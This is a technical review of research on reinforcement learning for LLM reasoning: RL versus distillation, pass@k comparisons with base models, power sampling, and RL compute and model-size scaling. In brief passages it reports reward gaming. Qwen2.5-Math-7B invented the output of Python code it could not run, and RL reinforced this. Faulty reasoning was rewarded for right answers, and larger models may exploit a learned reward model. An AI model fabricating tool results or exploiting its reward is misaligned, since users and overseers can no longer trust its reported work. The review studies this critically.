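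RL still took Qwen2.5-32B past the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on three of the four tests, including AIME, where it led by 7.8 points. Someone choosing in early 2025 between V3 as it was and a 32-billion-parameter model with this much RL would have got better mathematics from the smaller model, but longer answers. V3 stayed ahead on science questions, where knowledge matters more.

The best small model also owed its skill to RL, because it learned from answers that R1 had been trained through RL to produce. The two routes therefore complement each other. A developer can run RL once, on a large model that responds well to it, and use the resulting answers to improve any number of small ones. DeepSeek did this for six models. The Qwen ones scored 28.9% on AIME at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added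 only 2.9 points, so the 14-billion-parameter model already had most of the benefit. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

R1's training cost about $294,000, excluding pretraining. That is a lot to spend on one small model, but spread over six it comes to about $49,000 each. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, so other developers could use R1 to generate their own training examples without paying to train it.

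DeepSeek did not run RL on the distilled models, although it expected that doing so could improve them substantially.

### Short runs and long runs

A study of smaller models seems to contradict that expectation. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a model with 950 million parameters. They reported that its base version scored 57.0% on GSM8K after RL and 74.0% after supervised fine-tuning on answers from large models. Adding RL to the fine-tuned model brought no significant improvement.

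The size of the gap is uncertain because the 74.0% may come from the wrong test. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the fine-tuned model scored 67.5% on GSM8K and 74.0% on MATH-500. If the 57.0% is a GSM8K score, the gap would be 10.5 points instead of 17.

More importantly, Zhao and colleagues ran RL for only 100 steps with 256 answers each, or 25,600 answers in total. The fine-tuning used 6.2 million examples and went through the reasoning data four times. The result shows that a good set of examples beats a very short RL run, but it is weak evidence of what RL could do for a model of this size.

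The two runs of He and colleagues lasted 4,380 and 3,440 steps, with 2,048 answers per step. The longer one produced about 9 million answers, 350 times as many as the MobileLLM run. Both began with models of 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from larger ones:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 before RL | After RL | Average of nine tests before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.9 | 52.6 | 37.7 | 54.9 |
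| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 58.8 | 69.7 | 56.7 | 64.3 |

Scores rose steadily throughout. On AIME, the first model gained about half a point per 100 steps on average, and each step used eight times as many answers as a step in Zhao and colleagues' run. At a similar rate, 100 of their smaller steps would produce almost no gain, which is what they saw when they added RL to their fine-tuned model.

He and colleagues argue that RL is most useful once distillation has stopped helping, because a student model can learn only so much from a given teacher. Their table suggests checking first whether distillation has stopped helping. Even after RL, the DeepSeek model scored lower, on AIME and on average, than the Nemotron model had before any RL. A developer with the DeepSeek model would have done better to switch to the Nemotron model, which has the same number of parameters, and then run RL on that.

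### The starting model and the questions

*Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* (2025), by researchers at Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect, provides better evidence that the gain from RL depends on model size. Q is a language for financial databases, and there is little Q code online for models to learn from. The researchers continued the pretraining of five Qwen2.5 models on Q code, fine-tuned them on solved problems and then applied GRPO. RL improved every model except the smallest (1.5 billion parameters), which usually got worse. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gained the most.

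The largest model solved 59% of the test problems at the first attempt, 29.5 points more than Claude Opus 4. The smallest finished 29.2 points behind Opus 4, so it must have solved almost none. Yet the researchers write that all their models beat GPT-4.1, so the smallest had presumably been useful before RL. If so, RL made it much worse, possibly because of the training settings. The researchers used the same learning rate for all five sizes and did most of their tuning on the two largest. In the negotiation experiments with Gemma, tripling a shared learning rate made RL work on the smaller models.

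The data set was also small, with only 542 training problems, and sampling four answers per problem at a time is probably too few for a model that rarely writes working Q. The researchers concluded that a model needed at least 14 billion parameters to make real progress on Q. That may be true for an unfamiliar language with little data, but He and colleagues' results show that it isn't a general minimum for RL.

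RL can help even smaller models when the questions are easy enough. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with distillation on eight base models, using the same questions for both. Its scores are averages over GSM8K and two sets of problems from MATH.

| Base model | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
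|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

RL added 16 points to the score of a model with only half a billion parameters. However, a model's starting score only roughly predicts how much it will gain from RL. Gemma 2B started well above Llama-3.2-3B but gained only 4.1 points, compared with 22.1 for Llama.

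### The teacher and its answers

RL beat distillation for seven of the eight models, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The most likely reason is that the students had much less to copy. DeepSeek's teacher was R1, and its examples included long chains of reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues trained most students on one answer per question from Qwen2.5-14B after RL. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens in RL training and testing, which is ample for school mathematics but leaves little room for the long reasoning that raised scores on AIME.

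They tried to strengthen distillation by letting the teacher attempt each question eight times and keeping only a correct answer, but this added about one point, not enough to change the result. They didn't test a teacher as far ahead of its students as R1 was of Qwen2.5-32B, so their findings don't overturn DeepSeek's. RL also didn't always lead on the Qwen models, and where it did, the lead was small, between 1.0 and 4.5 points.

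The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model often wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. The made-up output was right often enough to earn rewards, so RL reinforced this behavior. Distillation on the teacher's answers, which contained no such code, removed it.

Distillation followed by RL was best in all five cases that Javaheri and colleagues tested. In their explanation, distillation heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student tries more approaches, including some that fail. RL concentrates on approaches that already work, so running distillation first gives it more correct answers to find. On the Qwen models, the combination beat RL alone by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, which may not justify paying for both. On Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2B, it added more than 6 points.

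RL can have another advantage over more distillation if the model will face unfamiliar questions. Woodward and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using synthetic problems in quantum field theory. They trained one version with RL and another to imitate correct solutions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both improved on every test set, but the imitation version gained mostly on synthetic problems like those in its training, while the RL version did better on problems adapted from textbooks, lecture notes and research papers.

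## Sampling the untrained base model many times

Since RL can only reinforce answers that a model already produces sometimes, an alternative is to leave the base model frozen, ask it each question hundreds of times and keep a correct answer. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University reported that base models used this way solve more problems than the same models after RL. Most later tests have produced the same result, which supports the view that RL mainly makes existing solutions more likely. But the result is weak evidence against paying for RL, because few users can make hundreds of attempts and recognise the one that worked.

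### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly against versions that another group had trained with GRPO. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

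The researchers used the standard pass@k formula, usually with 128, 256 or 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

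| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By the end of RL training, the model could solve about 43 fewer Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts than before training. On MATH-500, it could solve five more problems than the base model after 150 steps, but four fewer by the end.

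Most of the loss in pass@256 came late in training. On Omni-MATH, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, while the next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the gain in pass@1. By step 450 the model had trained on each problem about 29 times, so a larger training set might have reduced the loss in pass@256.

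The base model also solved nearly everything that the RL-trained one did. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods do not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, raised the score at every number of samples k, as expected if the teacher supplies solutions that the student lacks.

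### What pass@256 hides

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 tries is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

If RL raises the success rate from 2% to 80%, pass@256 can gain only 0.6 percentage points. But the average number of attempts needed for a correct answer falls from 50 to 1.25, which for most users is enough to make a useless model useful.

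Pass@256 can also exaggerate a loss. If RL lowers the success rate on another problem from 2% to 0.1%, pass@1 drops by only 1.9 percentage points, but pass@256 drops from 99.4% to 22.6%. Pass@256 mostly reflects whether a model's success rate on each problem is well above or well below 1 in 256.

### When more attempts can replace RL

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 base model with GRPO and tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their results give a better idea of how many attempts it takes to replace RL:

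| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

Four attempts by the smaller base model were about as good as one attempt after RL. The base model's answers were half as long as the RL model's, so the four attempts used about twice as many tokens. For someone with a few thousand questions and a way to check the answers, sampling four times is probably cheaper than an RL run.

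But the RL-trained model can make several attempts too. At both sizes, it was still ahead at 128 attempts, and the base model matched or beat it only at 256.

In the table, RL on the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same pass@1, 19.8%, as switching to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger base model had a clear advantage only at 256 attempts. RL on the 8-billion-parameter model gave a pass@1 of 28.3%.

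Without a checker to pick out a correct answer, extra attempts help much less. One option is to take the most common answer. With 16 answers from the smaller base model, this was right 16.7% of the time, averaged over the four years, which is worse than a single answer from the RL-trained model. With a checker, the same 16 attempts would have scored 30%.

Repeated sampling therefore suits tasks such as writing code that has a good set of tests, or proofs that a computer can check. It doesn't suit legal advice, where no program can pick the right answer, or an agent that spends money or sends emails, where failed attempts do harm. It also becomes expensive at high volume, because every question needs the extra attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated more generally how RL compute trades off against inference compute.

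### Lucky guesses

One objection to the Tsinghua result is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The risk is serious on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone making 1,024 random guesses at each problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of them.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500, where the base model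 soon found correctly reasoned solutions, and RL training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. In a large group of attempts, GRPO then gives those with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36. But faulty reasoning is still rewarded when it reaches the right answer, and late in the run many right answers to easy training questions still had faulty reasoning.

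Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. They also checked the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess. The base model had solved seven of these and had a valid solution for five, with one unclear case. The RL-trained model had valid solutions for four of the six it solved. The base model also caught up with the RL-trained model in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

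Lucky guesses therefore inflate the base model's scores on AIME but can't explain the whole pattern. The hand checks covered few problems, while the automated judge covered many but may have marked down the base model for its less orderly writing. Wen and colleagues show that RL makes sound reasoning more common, but they don't show that the base model was incapable of it.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most RL runs are too short and too focused on mathematics for the model to discover anything. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this case in 2025 with ProRL, a long run on many kinds of task. They started with the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and periodically replaced the reference copy in GRPO's drift penalty so that the model could move further from its starting point.

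Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, some of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared the resulting models with the starting one. They gave both at least 1,024 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. For the second ProRL model, the outcomes were:

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the RL-trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

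Some questions will have changed category by chance, since a model may or may not find a very rare solution. But chance would produce gains as well as losses, so it doesn't explain why there were 3.6 times as many losses as gains.

RL greatly improved the success rate on one attempt for some tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the rate rose from 12% to 96%, although both the starting model and the RL-trained model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, RL raised the one-attempt rate from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model still scored higher than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

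Long RL can therefore bring some solutions within reach that thousands of attempts by the starting model don't find. In these tests, it put more of them out of reach. (The starting model also solved three more AIME 2024 problems in 8,192 attempts, but with so many tries at a three-digit answer, that means little unless someone checks the reasoning.)

### Skills combined into new ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Their tasks used simple functions that transform a string of text. A model might know how to apply each function but not how to apply one to the result of another. If RL teaches that, it has added an ability, even though the model could already apply each function separately.

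Later work supports this when the RL questions themselves require combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, against 40.3% after RL on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5% respectively.

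Training a model on skills separately is usually not enough for it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematics skills after RL, but nearly always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well only if the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise RL did nothing, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The study notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. A possible reason is that a model with no experience of chains fails every attempt at a long one, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

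These experiments are the best evidence that RL can add solutions, but the new solutions combined skills the model already had. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), RL also taught models to combine programming skills, but they still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### Better sampling from a frozen model

If RL only makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method called power sampling. It raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and draws answers in proportion to the result. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no checker or training data.

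The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. This can favour a different answer from power sampling. Suppose an answer can start with A, which has one continuation, or with B, which has two. The complete answer through A has a probability of 40%, and each of those through B has 30%. At the matching low temperature, the model picks A only 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first token, at 60%. Power sampling picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

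Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so the method approximates them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. It picks a random point in the answer so far and rewrites everything after it.
3. A rule accepts or rejects the new version, favouring text that the base model finds more probable.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The table shows some of the scores, with GRPO trained on MATH problems for comparison. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

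| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave the Qwen model 87% of GRPO's gain, but lowering the temperature alone gave 67%. Power sampling's large wins over GRPO with Phi are weak evidence about RL in general, because GRPO had barely improved that model even on the mathematics it was trained on. Power sampling also kept the variety that RL tends to lose. With many attempts, it solved as many MATH-500 problems as the base model.

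The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows with answer length, so a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many at the same settings. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves compute by rewriting mainly where the model was uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues tried the original method on three base models and found that it improved MATH-500 scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points, about a fifth to a quarter of what RL added. Their gains were smaller partly because they compared the method with sampling at a fairly low temperature. On AIME, which is harder, the method brought no consistent gain, and more answers got stuck in repetition or ended without a result.

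In one experiment, the RL-trained model chose the next token wherever its first choice differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model wrote the rest. This raised the base model's pass@1 on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, which was 90% of the gain from RL. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, was enough alone to raise its score to 13.2%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at set points lowered its score to 4.5%.

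RL had therefore changed only a few decisions, but the researchers couldn't reproduce those changes with a simple rule or by favouring text that was likely under the base model. The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model, so accuracy can improve with less loss of variety. The system doesn't avoid the expense of RL, since it needs the RL-trained model, and it adds computation by running both models for every token.

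### When RL widens the range

RL can raise or lower the score over many attempts, depending on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests.

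They explain both directions by treating RL as a change in how often a model picks each of its existing strategies. They prove that pass@N depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1 in N, such as the 2% problem. The model solves more problems within N attempts if RL makes a rare working strategy more common, and fewer if RL suppresses it. A higher pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy.

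They also sorted answers to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model. Sixteen attempts are too few to call those strategies new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 72% of sets of 16 attempts.

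Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame the loss of variety on supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on copies saved along the way. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, though some runs on such early copies failed. RL applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

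This finding conflicts with the Tsinghua result less than it seems to, because the study behind it stopped at 32 attempts, and in the AIME results above, RL-trained models were still well ahead at 64. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to base models and the range still narrowed, so supervised fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a base model could solve in several attempts, the better it generally scored after RL. Someone planning to run RL can therefore sample a few candidate models on the task first, at little cost, and spend the RL budget on the one that already succeeds sometimes.

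## How gains grow with RL compute and with model size

Once a run is well under way, each further GPU-hour of RL improves the model less than the one before, and the score eventually levels off. The final level depends on the training method, the data and the model, and larger models have mostly gained more from RL than small ones. The scaling studies therefore support running RL on a larger model more than they support leaving the larger model frozen.

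### The S-curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with RL compute. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 answers to each.

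The scores followed this curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)ᴮ)

- C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the share of answers that are correct at that point.
- R0 is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the most that RL can add.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. With a B of 1.7, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about 13 times as much compute. With a B of 1, it takes 81 times as much.

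The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. Its fitted values were a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a Cmid of 10,909 GPU-hours, which give these points on the curve:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 46% | 25 points |
| 20,000 | 74% | 27 points |
| 40,000 | 90% | 16 points |
| 80,000 | 97% | 7 points |
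| 160,000 (beyond the run) | 99% | 2 points |

On this curve, the gain per GPU-hour peaks at about 5,000 hours, when the model has made a fifth of its total gain, and then falls quickly. An hour between 40,000 and 80,000 adds about a thirtieth as much as an hour between 5,000 and 10,000. The second half of the run, 50,000 GPU-hours, added less than 5% of the total gain, or at most about 3 percentage points even if the model started from a score of zero.

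The curve does not fit the beginning of a run well. Scores climb unusually fast during the first pass through the problems, so Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting it.

### A ceiling that depends on the recipe

Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling several times without changing the model, so it is not a fixed limit on what the model can learn. In one early experiment, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio between them. The extra precision brings these probabilities closer together.

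Switching the update rule from DAPO to the newer CISPO also raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. GRPO and DAPO ignore a token once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO keeps the token but caps its weight in the update.

Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but they slowed the early part of training:

| Setting | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
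| 8B model, standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, answers up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8B model, batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Someone who compared the first two settings after 3,000 GPU-hours would prefer short answers, but that would be the right choice only for a small budget.

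Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average the update over tokens, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers. The paper is inconsistent about two others. Its abstract lists the order of the questions and the method for generating answers while the weights are changing among the choices that affect only speed. Yet in one experiment the ceiling rose when the researchers stopped repeating questions that the model already got right at least 90% of the time, and in an appendix they attribute a higher ceiling to the generation method.

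The length of the runs may explain some of this. Many of the early comparisons stopped at about 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some settings became unstable beyond that, so their ceilings are extrapolations. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling stayed within 0.02 each time, about as much as it varies between identical runs, and the choices mostly affected how fast the model approached it. A single setting therefore seems to matter much less when the rest of the recipe is sound.

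Reports that RL has stopped helping need the same scrutiny, since the training settings may be at fault. When the researchers tried a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, training became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers reached the length limit.

### A larger model under the same recipe

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a sparse model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. If that sixth is relative to the smaller model's longest run, Scout needed about 17,000 GPU-hours to pass the performance the smaller model reached in 100,000. Scout's fitted ceiling of 0.710 is also higher than any of the smaller model's, so according to these fits, the smaller model could not have caught up with any amount of extra RL under the same recipe.

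GPU-hours already include the extra compute used to train Scout on each token. They don't include pretraining or the compute used to answer questions afterwards, which is about twice as high per token for Scout. The two models also differ in architecture and presumably in pretraining data, so size may not explain the whole gap.

Both models received RL, so the result shows that a large RL budget is better used on the larger model, but not how Scout would have compared if left frozen. Scout passed half of its possible gain only after 4,242 GPU-hours, so leaving it frozen would have given up a large gain.

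### Learning speed from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Changing only the size requires models from one family. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran GRPO on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, with about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong, and found that it fell as a power of the compute C:

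log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) is a constant for each model size N. The slope k(N), which they call learning efficiency, sets how quickly errors fall as compute grows:

k(N) = Kmax ÷ (1 + N0 ÷ N)

Kmax is the highest possible slope, and a model with N0 parameters has half that slope. For the base models, one fit gives a Kmax of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion. The middle columns below are calculated from these two values, and the last column shows the score each base model reached after RL.

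| Parameters | k(N) | Errors removed by ten times the compute | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0 |
| 1.5B | 0.014 | 3% | 11.6 |
| 3B | 0.025 | 6% | 18.2 |
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8 |
| 14B | 0.070 | 15% | 45.0 |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0 |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7 |

Larger models learn faster throughout the table, but each increase in size adds less speed among the largest ones. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raises the share of errors removed by five percentage points, and going from 32 to 72 billion, a similar proportional increase, raises it by three. Under the formula, even an infinitely large model would remove only 27% of errors. But below about 9 billion parameters, each doubling in size adds more speed than the last.

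Even with a constant slope, each tenfold increase in compute gains fewer percentage points than the one before. If the 72-billion-parameter model gets half the problems wrong, ten times the compute reduces its error rate to 38%, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 30%.

Each training step takes more compute for a larger model, which can cancel its advantage when compute is limited. In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Tan and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters and reported that the larger model was ahead at any given compute budget. The final version repeats that larger models "consistently outperform" smaller ones at equal compute, but it also reports that the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one, because the same compute allowed it more steps. The first version's rule therefore seems to hold for small and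 medium models but not for short runs with models near the top of the size range.

The slopes for small models may be too low because Tan and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size. In Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiation study, doing this made small models look slower to learn. The model size at which learning speed levels off is also uncertain. N0 ranges from 11.5 to 28.3 billion across the fits for Qwen, and Tan and colleagues tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters.

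### How much RL adds at each size

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-curve to the same runs to estimate the most each base model could gain from RL, as distinct from how fast it learns. The estimates are 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. The gain grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters but not beyond that, although the largest model also had fewer errors left to remove. The estimates come from the first 30% of each run, so the small drop between 32 and 72 billion may not be real.

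The same fit allows a rough comparison with a frozen model. The 72-billion-parameter model finished RL at 60.7%, after making between half and all of its 31-point gain, so it must have started between 30% and 45%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% after RL. If the fit is right, RL brought it at least level with a model five times its size that had no RL. But these are base models, and some of the gain probably came from learning to give answers in the required format. An instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter model would be harder to match.

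Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, and they concluded that the pattern comes from the training process, not the model's architecture. That holds for the shape of the curve, but the two families learn at very different speeds. Ten times the compute removes about 16% of errors for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 21% for the instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, at 17%, learns slightly faster than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the choice of family can matter as much as doubling the size.

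The close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each model has its own constant E(N) and almost any steadily falling curve looks close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The predictions are better evidence, since a formula fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters gave about the right slope for the 72-billion-parameter model.

### Reusing the same questions

RL can reuse a small set of questions many times with little loss in performance. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same total number of examples but varied how often each question appeared. Repeating every question up to 25 times did no significant harm, so about 2,000 different questions worked nearly as well as 50,000. At 100 repeats, or about 500 questions, the models began to overfit.

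This is encouraging for a company with a small set of problems, but the test counted only single attempts. Reusing the problems many times may still make a model's solutions less varied. This may have happened in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where pass@256 fell while pass@1 kept rising.

The gains also stayed mostly within mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions barely changed at any size, and some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. A larger model learns the trained skill faster, but it doesn't seem to transfer that skill to other subjects much better than a smaller one does.

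### When larger models gained less

In earlier work, Hou and colleagues (2024) found instead that larger models gained less from RL on human feedback when the reward model stayed the same size.

The fixed reward model is a likely reason. A stronger language model is more likely to already write answers that the reward model can't tell apart, or to find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A program that checks a final number doesn't become less accurate as the language model improves. The two results are therefore compatible, but a buyer whose task needs a learned reward model has less reason to expect that a larger language model will gain more. The buyer may also need to pay for a better reward model.

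### Dividing a fixed budget

A fixed RL compute budget can go toward training a larger model or training a smaller one for longer. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared these options using instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained with LoRA and gave larger models proportionally fewer steps. In one set-up, the 1.5B model got 100 steps, the 3B model 50 and the 7B model 21.

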